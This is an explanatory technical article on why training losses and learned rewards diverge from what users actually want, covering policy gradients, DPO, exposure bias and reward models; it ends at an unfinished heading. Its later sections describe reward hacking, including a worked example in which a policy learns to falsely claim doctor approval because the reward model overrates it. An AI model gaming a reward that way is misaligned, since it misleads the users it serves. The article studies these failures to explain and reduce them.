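# The gap between a training loss and what the user wants in interactive generation, and how to measure it

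## What does a training loss reward, and what does the user want?

A generative model is a program that produces text, code or images in reply to a request. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical weights to improve a score that a computer can calculate. Users care instead about getting something they can use, such as a letter they can send or a program that runs. They usually get it over several exchanges, each of which takes some reading and typing. Improving the score often makes the model more useful to them, but not always.

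Suppose a user types "write me a short article on optimism". She wants a warm but not sugary piece of about 400 words for a hospital ward's newsletter, though she mentions none of this. If a model immediately writes 900 fluent words in the style of a motivational speaker, it has more or less done what she literally asked, but she will spend the next ten minutes getting the article shortened and toned down. This example is adapted from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which the model asks about tone before it writes.

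A *policy*, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply in each context (the conversation so far). A *loss* is a number that training lowers, and a *reward* is a number that training raises. The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight in the model. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

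### Learning from a score that has no slope

Gradient descent needs a differentiable loss with a usable slope. The standard loss for language models has one. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text, and a slight change in a weight changes that probability slightly. Many other scores have no usable slope. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. A tiny change in one weight almost always leaves the summary, and therefore its ROUGE score, unchanged. When a larger change alters a word, the score changes abruptly.

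It is tempting to put the whole trouble down to this. Nobody can differentiate a user's satisfaction, so developers train on something they can differentiate. But a technique called the policy gradient gets round the obstacle. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation, which is short. Let R(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x. The expected score is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all replies y.

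Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

an average over replies that the model itself produces. R enters only as a multiplier, and nobody has to differentiate it. In practice the training program samples some replies, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. It usually subtracts a baseline first: if three drafts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the program can take off the average of 0.5, so that the first draft becomes less likely and the third more likely. The price is noise, because the estimate rests on a handful of samples.

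Text generation has used this method since at least 2015, when *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* described training a text generator with it on ROUGE-2 and on BLEU, a similar metric for translation. The paper adds that any other metric could be used instead. A survey, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), lists the method as a way to train directly on such metrics.

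In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles. It reached a ROUGE-1 score of 38.30 with ordinary word prediction and 41.16 with the policy gradient. But they warned that ROUGE can increase without a summary becoming more readable or relevant, so they blended the two objectives. The blend scored 39.87, lower than the policy gradient alone, but they reported that it made summaries more readable. The policy gradient had made the loss match the metric, but the metric still didn't fully measure what readers wanted.

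In principle, R could be the user's own verdict, but that verdict is hard to obtain. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) points out that the system and its user share a goal, but only the user can observe their own experience, and most people leave no rating.

### Two scores for one policy

The user's side of the comparison can be written down even though nobody can compute it. Let g be the user's goal, including everything she left unsaid, and let t be the whole conversation, her messages and the model's replies together. Let U(t, g) be what that conversation is worth to her: how well the result meets g, less the time and effort it took. The *user objective* is then

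V(π) = E[ U(t, g) ],

where g is the goal of a user picked at random and t is a random conversation between that user and π. Wu and colleagues use almost the same construction, with a hidden goal and a reward for the complete conversation that covers both task success and costs such as time.

The *training objective* J(π) is the computable quantity that training raises (for a loss, its negative). In ordinary language-model training, J is the average log-probability that π gives to the tokens of a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it is the average reward for π's replies to a fixed collection of prompts. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Their J is the score from a reward model (a network trained to predict which replies people prefer),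 minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, plus a term for continuing to predict ordinary web text. Each training episode ends after one reply.

There is a *gap* when gains in J don't bring matching gains in V. It can arise because J does not include g, and because J averages over the developers' prompts, which may differ from what users bring. J also often scores a single reply, while V scores a conversation. This last difference matters even if every reply is scored fairly. Wu and colleagues note that high rewards at each turn need not add up to a high reward for the whole. For example, a good introduction and a good conclusion, written separately, may not make a coherent article.

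An example with invented numbers shows how this can change which reply the model learns to give. Suppose 60% of the people who type the optimism request would be happy with a standard upbeat draft, and the rest want something else. A draft that is right the first time is worth 1 to the user, and a wrong draft that she has to read, reject and have redone is worth 0.5. A short question about tone and length, followed by the right draft, is worth 0.9, because answering takes a moment. Drafting at once is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, so asking is better. But if a judge scores only the first reply, and gives a complete article 0.8 and a bare question 0.3, training on those scores teaches the model to draft. Training the model to ask every time would not fix this, because drafting is better when more than 80% of users want the standard draft.

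V is an average, so a policy can raise it while serving a minority of users worse. Li and colleagues assume that users have roughly the same notion of utility, which is convenient for their method, but some other user would have loved the 900 words.

### From the goal to the trained model

A user's goal is represented first by a request, then by someone's feedback, then by a reward or loss, and finally by the trained model. Each step can lose part of what the user wants.

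Users often do not state their intentions in full, as Wu and colleagues observe, and some begin with only a vague idea of what they need. If the woman with the newsletter realizes that she wants 400 words only after seeing a 900-word draft, no one could have inferred that length from her request.

Feedback usually comes from someone other than the user. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers to write model answers and rank the models' outputs, mostly for prompts that other people had submitted. Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip any task that was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that a labeller's reading may differ from what the user meant. Skipping unclear tasks also probably removed some of the requests for which a clarifying question would have been most useful. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6%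 of the time, so for about a quarter of comparisons the verdict depended on who was judging.

Something subtler can also be lost at this point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. For instance, a labeller who thinks that subheadings help readers will rank drafts with subheadings higher. The reward then favours subheadings everywhere, including in a 400-word newsletter piece where they are a nuisance.

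Developers then have to turn the feedback into a number. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen on which they made the choice. Developers who write a formula by hand, based on clicks for example, don't need annotators but have to guess what users value, and Li and colleagues argue that such formulas rarely match users' actual experience. Next-token training has no feedback stage and uses existing text as the standard, which people wrote for their own purposes.

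The last link is from the reward to the model. Training stops before J reaches its maximum, and penalties like the one in InstructGPT deliberately keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert points out that companies keep their data and procedures closed, so outsiders can't tell whether a finished model reflects the instructions the annotators received.

Repairing one link does not repair the others, so it matters which one failed. For example, a reward model that predicted the contractors' rankings perfectly would still contain no information about the hospital ward.

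### Failures that look similar

A disappointing article is not yet evidence of a gap, since three other failures produce the same disappointment.

The model may simply lack the ability. One way to check is to give it the whole brief (reader, tone, length) and sample a hundred replies. If the ward is in Wales, the reply has to be in Welsh, and none of the hundred is grammatical, then the network can't write Welsh, and a more faithful reward would not have fixed that. The InstructGPT results show the opposite situation. Labellers preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and the same basic architecture but was trained only to predict text. It is hard to believe that the larger network was less able. GPT-3 also did better when the prompt included a few well-chosen examples, so it had at least some of the ability, which the plain request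 did not bring out.

Poor optimisation means that J is lower than it could be. For example, two training runs might use the same network, data and loss. One takes steps that are too large, so its loss stays high and its articles ramble. The other takes smaller steps, reaches a lower loss and writes better articles. Both J and V are higher in the second run, so the objective did not cause the first run's poor articles.

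A model that generalises poorly has a high J on the prompts it was trained on and a low J on new ones. For example, it might earn a high reward on newsletter requests from customers whose prompts were in the training data, and a much lower reward on newsletter requests from other customers. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user to detect this kind of drop, so that the test prompts came only from people with no prompts in the training data.

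The remaining case is the gap proper, where J is high on fresh prompts but V stays low, even though the model can produce a better reply. In the newsletter case, the reward model gives the 900-word draft a top score, but the same policy writes a good 400-word piece once it has the full brief.

The gap is not always clearly distinct from poor generalisation to new inputs. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks with instructions attached, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the result 78% of the time. They attribute this partly to such collections leaning towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. One could equally call this poor generalisation or a gap, since the choice of tasks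 is part of J and the developers chose tasks that few users bring. Calling it a gap seems more useful, because developers can change which tasks they train on.

### "Objective mismatch", and an objection

Ouyang and colleagues made the best-known version of the complaint. They called the language-modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

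The term *objective mismatch* comes from earlier work on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best actions. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, applied the term to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure behind InstructGPT. They describe a mismatch between the reward model, the policy and the evaluation, which developers tend to assume will improve together. They grant that next-token prediction has a mismatch too, but they worry more about reinforcement learning because they distrust the common assumption that a rising reward is direct proof that the model is getting better.

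*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) uses the term "objective mismatch" more broadly, for any difference between the training objective and the objective at deployment, which is to serve a particular user's goals. The gap between J and V is an objective mismatch in this sense. The paper also explains that nobody simply trains on the deployment objective because, for many tasks, such as giving a user a funny answer, it is impossible to write down as a target.

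Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to talking about a loss as if it expressed a goal, which the discussion above encourages. He argues that a loss is a computation that supplies updates to a network's weights, which change how the network processes later inputs. If someone says a loss function is "aligned with" writing good novels, it is unclear what anyone should expect to observe. He also argues that a network selected for high reward does not necessarily pursue reward. Turner wants developers to say what kind of thinking they hope to produce and why their chosen loss and data should produce it.

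Much of this seems right, and it is a reason to avoid loose talk of what a loss "wants". But comparing V and J doesn't require such talk. Both score a policy by its behavior, so we can check whether policies that do better on one also do better on the other without assuming anything about what goes on inside the network. The InstructGPT paper contains a small example of such a comparison, though its ratings came from labellers and are only a proxy for V. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on example answers written by their contractors, the loss on held-out answers got worse after the first pass through the data, while human ratings of the outputs kept improving with further passes.

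The comparison also helps somewhat in predicting which bad behaviour will survive training. Gradient descent tends to remove behaviour that raises the loss, so bad behaviour is most likely to survive if the loss does not penalise it. But Turner's point still applies, because many different policies can have the same J on the training prompts and treat users quite differently elsewhere. Which one a developer gets depends on the starting network, the data and the sequence of updates, not on J alone.

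## Why can a low loss on fixed data go with poor generated text?

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, and the loss on this task can be calculated exactly. A model with a low loss can still write bad text, because the loss measures how well it predicts text that people wrote, while users read text that the model generates.

### What next-token training minimises

Let p be the distribution that the training documents come from, and let y be a document of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The next-token cross-entropy of a policy π is

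L(π) = −E[ log π(y₁) + log π(y₂ | y₁) + … + log π(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ],

where the average runs over documents drawn from p. The terms in the bracket add up to log π(y), the log-probability of the whole document. Adding and subtracting log p(y) then splits the loss in two:

L(π) = E[ −log p(y) ] + E[ log p(y)/π(y) ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The other term is the KL divergence from data to model, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. So minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising this divergence.

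The direction of the divergence matters because the loss averages only over documents that p produces. If π gives a real document almost no probability, p(y)/π(y) is enormous and the loss rises sharply. If π gives probability to garbage, the garbage never enters the average, and the loss rises only because real documents get slightly less probability. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data that fell into separate clusters. Minimising the KL divergence gave a broad curve that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gave a narrow curve that covered only one cluster. With a model flexible enough to match the data exactly, all three measures would have led to the same answer.

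An example in the same paper, which its authors credit to van den Oord and Dambre, puts a number on how little garbage can cost. They used images, but it carries over to text. Take an excellent language model e and a source of noise q, and combine them:

m(y) = 0.01 e(y) + 0.99 q(y).

This model writes noise for 99 documents out of 100. But since q(y) cannot be negative,

log m(y) ≥ log 0.01 e(y) = log e(y) − ln 100,

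so its loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, worse per document. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token. If the excellent model has a loss of 3 nats per token, its total for the document is 1,500, and the total for the model that mostly writes noise is at most 1,504.6.

Suppose the noise is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the excellent model e gives each real token a probability of 0.05. At the start of a document, the odds are 1 to 99 that m is using its good component. The first real token is 2,500 times likelier under that component than under the noise, so the odds become about 25 to 1, and after another token they are over 60,000 to 1. About 4.57 of the 4.61 nats therefore fall on the first token, and from the third token onwards m predicts almost as well as e. During evaluation, real text quickly shifts m's predictions to the good component, but when m generates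 a document by itself, it has no real text to correct it.

Theis and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, such a mixture can still work well in applications that supply real input, such as filling in the missing part of an image. A user who pastes in three paragraphs and asks for a fourth might notice nothing wrong, but she would notice if each reply were newly drawn from either the sensible part of the mixture or the noise.

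One objection is that nobody builds models like this, and that in practice a lower loss has usually gone with better text. Some older evidence from images points the same way. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which models with higher likelihoods produced image patches that people more easily mistook for real ones. They warn that the patches were small, and that the correlation might disappear among models trained on different objectives. It could still hold among language models that all minimise the same cross-entropy.

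A sufficiently low loss would rule out the mixture example. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an inequality that bounds the drop in quality. If each document's quality is scored between 0 and 1, the model's average quality falls short of the data's by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions (another measure of how far apart they are), and the square of that distance never exceeds the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats per document would therefore guarantee an average quality at most 0.1 below that of the training text. But for a 500-token document this is 0.00002 nats per token, and nobody could confirm that a model had reached it, because the measured loss includes H(p), which is unknown. The mixture is a worst case, so it shows that the measured loss alone cannot rule out bad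 text, but not that a low loss usually hides it.

### Predicting from someone else's words

Even a model with no hidden noise component faces a milder version of the same problem. Training programs compute next-token loss by *teacher forcing*. When the model predicts the 200th word of an article in training, it gets the 199 words that the human author wrote, but when it writes an article for a user, it gets its own 199 words. Suppose it is writing the hospital newsletter piece and slips into the tone of a motivational speaker at word 40. Few training documents change from a gentle note to patients into a motivational speech, so the model has had little training on continuing such text, and further mistakes become more likely. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, a term from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the 2015 paper that trained text generators on ROUGE-2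 and BLEU.

Robotics researchers had already met the problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recordings. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action, and next-token prediction is a special case of it. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analysed how the errors add up. Suppose a task has T steps and the learner errs with probability ε at each step of the expert's path. If the first error takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong, an error at step t leads to T − t + 1 bad steps. Multiplying by ε and summing over all steps gives an expected total of about εT²/2 bad steps, which the usual bound rounds up to εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If the learner can recover, so that each error leads to only about one bad step, the expected total is of the order of εT, or 0.1. Doubling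 the task's length quadruples the larger figure and doubles the smaller one.

But a learner that has only watched flawless demonstrations has never seen how to recover. An algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, supplies the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
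3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the existing data and retrain on all of it.
5. Go back to step 2, and after enough rounds keep the policy that does best.

For the newsletter piece, an editor would read the model's half-finished drafts and supply the next word at each point, including words that recover from a bad start to a sentence. (In interactive editing, the editor would supply the next edit.) This takes a lot of an expert's time and helps only if recovery is possible. The bound for DAgger is proportional to μT, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. μ is small for a clumsy adjective but large for deleting the user's only copy of a file, and when it is large the bound is no better than the one for training on fixed data.

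For years, theory seemed to show that plain imitation was at a serious disadvantage on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that much of this disadvantage came from how earlier analyses measured error, which was by counting wrong actions step by step. The paper instead studied the logarithmic loss, which language models train on, and showed that it controls the probability that a whole sequence contains any disagreement with the expert. A learner and a deterministic expert that start from the same point visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of ever disagreeing is the same whichever one is followed. If one sequence in a thousand contains a disagreement, the learner adds at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 bad steps on average over a 100-step sequence, even if a single disagreement ruins all 100 steps.

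The number of demonstrations the learner needs then grows in proportion to T, not T², when each step earns its own reward. When the range of the total reward is fixed regardless of length, as when the finished article is graded pass or fail, the number need not grow with T at all. Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can improve on plain imitation for every class of policies.

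These results assume that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly. They are also weaker when the expert is random, as human writers are, since two of them will continue the same sentence differently. With a random expert and a reward at every step, the T² growth can return, and querying the expert does not remove it in general. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. Longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably worse in a walking task or an Atari game, but longer sequences did in a small language task that involved closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex when the sequences are longer.

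The assumption about the weights is the doubtful one, because nobody expects a network to reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases where this assumption fails. In these cases, the best available model is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the data, but training on the logarithmic loss picks a model at a squared distance of the order of ε²T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. If ε² is 0.0001 and the text is 1,000 tokens long, the squared distance rises from 0.0001 to roughly 0.1. They also proved that for any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, the penalty can be at least proportional to T. The data contain enough information to avoid this penalty, but the only known method requires an impractical amount of computation. For a simplified class of language models, they showed that no efficient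 algorithm can do very much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation of generating text one token at a time. Together, the two papers suggest that this is too strong, because how errors grow with length depends on how badly the model fits the data and whether it can recover from its errors. Neither paper's theorems settle how close real language models come to the worst case, which is an empirical question.

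### When is a substitute loss good enough?

A spam filter should make few wrong decisions, but the number of wrong decisions, like a ROUGE score, has no usable gradient, so developers minimise a smooth *surrogate loss* instead. In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out when minimising the surrogate also minimises the number of wrong decisions between two classes. It does so if the surrogate is *calibrated*, meaning that for every possible mix of labels, the prediction that minimises the surrogate also leads to the best decision.

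Suppose 70% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. The average logistic loss, −log σ(z) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is smallest when the score of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is positive, so the model picks A, the reply most annotators prefer. The same holds for any other split of opinion, so the logistic loss is calibrated.

The theory of surrogate losses does not carry over to open-ended generation because several of its conditions fail. It requires the examples used to judge a model to come from the same distribution as its training data, but a text generator has to continue from its own words. Its guarantee also concerns the minimum over all possible functions, which a network of limited size may be unable to reach. Finally, it requires the surrogate and the real target to concern the same decision, but choosing the better of two finished replies is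 a different task from writing one.

### A wider margin between two replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the logistic loss to exactly this kind of choice. It starts from a goal close to the one behind InstructGPT: maximise a reward r(x, y), minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from a reference model π_ref (usually the model before preference training). The policy that does this best is

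π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

If the probability that people prefer one reply to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, Z(x) cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. For a chosen reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, this leaves the loss

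−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

Developers can minimise it on a fixed collection of pairs, without training a separate reward model or sampling any new text.

The loss depends only on the difference in the square brackets, the *margin*. Suppose the reference model gives both replies a log-probability of −100, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. If training moves the chosen reply to −90 and the rejected one to −110, the margin is 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13. If training moves them to −110 and −130, the margin and the loss are the same, but the chosen reply is about 22,000 times less likely than before training. Training has then moved probability from both replies to others, which no annotator compared and which may be better or worse.

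Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let w be the gradient of the chosen reply's log-probability and l the gradient of the rejected one's. A small training step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: C( ‖w‖² − w·l ), rejected: C( w·l − ‖l‖² ),

where C is a positive number. The margin changes by C‖w − l‖², which is never negative. But if the two gradients point in similar directions, w·l can be larger than ‖w‖², and then the chosen reply becomes less likely. With ‖w‖² = 4, ‖l‖² = 9 and w·l = 5, the chosen reply's log-probability falls by C and the rejected one's by 4C, while the margin grows by 3C. Replies that share many words tend to have similar gradients. Two drafts of the newsletter piece that differ only in their last paragraph would be a typical case, because pushing down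 the rejected draft also pushes down the paragraphs that it has in common with the chosen one.

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues on a dataset of summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected replies fell during training with a Llama-3 model of 8 billion weights. Both rose with a Mistral model of 7 billion, which is a different concern if the rejected replies are unsafe. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a fall is not always harmful, since in many datasets the chosen reply is only the better of two mediocre ones. It is a problem when the developer wants the model to produce the chosen replies, such as worked solutions by a stronger model.

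### Fixed pairs and fresh replies

DPO is normally an *offline* method, meaning its pairs come from a fixed dataset. An *online* method samples new replies from the current policy during training, has them judged, and updates the policy. This resembles step 2 of DAgger, with a preference model replacing the expert.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two with the same loss, a relative of DPO's that pushes the margin towards a fixed target. A large preference model stood in for human judges and labelled all the pairs. The online runs got their verdicts from a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs as the offline runs, so they had no extra information about what the judge liked. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and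 their best results were higher on all four datasets. (Both kinds got worse when training went on too long, an instance of overoptimisation.)

The offline policies got better at the task their loss described, but this improved their writing surprisingly little. Tang and colleagues tested whether these policies had learned the preferences by using each policy as a classifier, which picks the reply that has gained more log-probability relative to the starting model. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better replies. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy also correlated little with the quality of the generated text. In every run, the winning replies in the dataset became less likely during training, and the fall was steepest offline.

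The paper also tests several explanations for the gap. Training offline on a shuffled copy of everything an online run had generated hardly improved performance on most of the datasets. Pairs written entirely by the final, much better online policy did not help much either. Pairs in which at least one reply came from the starting model worked better. Larger policies narrowed the gap but did not close it. Whether the current policy might plausibly write the replies seems to matter more than how good they are. There were exceptions, notably a dataset of chat comparisons on which the shuffled data came close to the online result. The policies were also small by today's standards (most had 770 million weights), and no people judged the final outputs.

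Later work suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of online training without sampling constantly. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model to follow instructions. Under their model judge, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. They then changed the offline method in two ways. At regular intervals, they replaced the reference model, which ordinary DPO keeps fixed, with the policy from the previous training step. They also clipped the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, which limits how much any one token can affect an update. With both changes, offline training performed about as well as online training. Updating the reference accounted for most of the improvement, but it did not match online training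 without the clipping. For one of the methods they tried, the modified offline training was over six times faster than online training.

Liu and colleagues explain their result through prospect theory, a behavioural economics theory in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training works best when it reflects the probabilities that people perceive. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that findings about money gambles carry over to the outputs of language models. The experimental results don't depend on this assumption. A more ordinary explanation is that both changes keep each update close to what the model already does. The data requirement supports this, since the method did significantly worse on the quarter of the data that was least likely under the starting model. Tang and colleagues had also found that pairs close to the starting model worked best.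 Offline data seems to be good enough when it closely resembles on-policy data.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that DPO's score gives every token equal weight, so the first 10 tokens of a 500-token reply supply only 2% of the terms. But the opening strongly affects everything after it. To measure this effect, they cut off chosen and rejected replies at various points, had a model complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality between completions of chosen and rejected replies appeared very early and then levelled off. Their method, POET, cuts the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. Because the cut-off point varies between pairs, training has to separate good openings from bad ones at many lengths.

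POET raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral model from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares replies to 805 instructions. These win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long replies. Better openings may not be the reason for the gain, because POET also removes any difference in length between the two replies in each training pair. Xiao and colleagues compared POET with SamPO, which corrects for length by scoring a random subset of tokens, and D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight. They tried each method with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that divides a reply's log-probability by its length.

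| Added to the basic method | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| SamPO (random tokens) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| D²PO (early tokens weigh more) | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| POET (equal lengths) | 24.7 | 24.2 |

With DPO, SamPO achieved most of POET's gain without favouring the opening, so much of that gain probably came from correcting for length. SimPO already adjusts for length, and with SimPO, SamPO made no real difference while POET still added about four points. This is better evidence that openings matter, though it comes from a single base model. POET also raised the Mistral model's share of safe replies to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1%, which fits this explanation because the first few words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal.

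The method does not always help. With a Llama-3 model that was already instruction-tuned, the length-corrected win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the score on a set of harder technical questions fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. On another dataset, where shortening the replies more often changed which one was better, the length-corrected win rate fell by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues expect the same difficulty in mathematics, where two long solutions can differ only in the final answer.

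## Why does optimising a learned reward leave a gap?

Online training needs a score for every new reply, and a training run produces far more replies than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the new replies. The policy can then raise its score by writing better replies or ones that the reward model overrates.

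### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, so that it reads a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). To fit the scores to comparisons, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer reply y to reply y′ at

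P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where σ is again the logistic function. Training minimises the same logistic loss as DPO, applied here to the difference between the two replies' scores. The slope of this loss pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down. The size of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice. At p = 0.5 the push is 0.5, and at p = 0.95 it is only 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model predicts badly.

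The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt would change none of them. The model also assumes that one scale applies to everyone. If 70% of annotators prefer draft A to draft B, and 70% prefer B to C, it has to predict that 84% prefer A to C. Among real annotators, each with their own consistent ranking, the share could be as low as 40%.

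Developers then train the policy towards the same objective that DPO starts from, which is a high average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The weight λ plays the same role as β in the derivation of DPO. If λ = 0.1 and one reply scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's is e², or about 7.4, times as large under the best policy as under the reference policy. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from certain kinds of reply, and its scores are less trustworthy for other kinds.

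### What accuracy leaves out

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen reply higher. Lambert and Calandra put the usual maximum at 60% to 75%. Accuracy falls short of 100% partly because annotators disagree. A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy, for at least two reasons.

One reason for the gap is that the held-out comparisons used to test a reward model contain typical replies, while training searches for the replies with the highest scores. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a policy close to the best one. But for any fixed level of error, they found realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to a bad policy.

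A small error in the reward model can be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's health articles falsely claims that doctors have approved it, and the reward model wrongly adds one point for the claim. About one comparison in 500 involves such an article, so the reward model can still be right on 99.8% of comparisons. If nothing else about these articles affects their score, training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the false claim by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the claim appears in 96% of articles. With λ = 0.2, it appears in 13%. Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems remain when the policy is regularised, as it is with a KL penalty.

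Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Three drafts that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have the same ranking as three that score 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, but after subtracting the average, the policy gradient weights the best draft by 0.3 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the speed of learning to the *reward variance*, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own replies. It proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least of the order of the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

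The main experiment used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward, and trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights against several substitutes. One substitute had perfect accuracy because it kept the order of the true scores and only shrank the differences between them. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own replies correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

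After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, since Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The researchers also tested four public reward models on several language models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. So a reward model's rank on a public benchmark is not enough to choose one for a particular policy.

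Low variance is strictly an optimisation problem, since J itself rises slowly. It belongs here because it can prevent a more accurate reward model from giving better results, and because its effect depends on the optimisation method. If developers instead sample several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, only the ranking matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

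### How far can training push a proxy?

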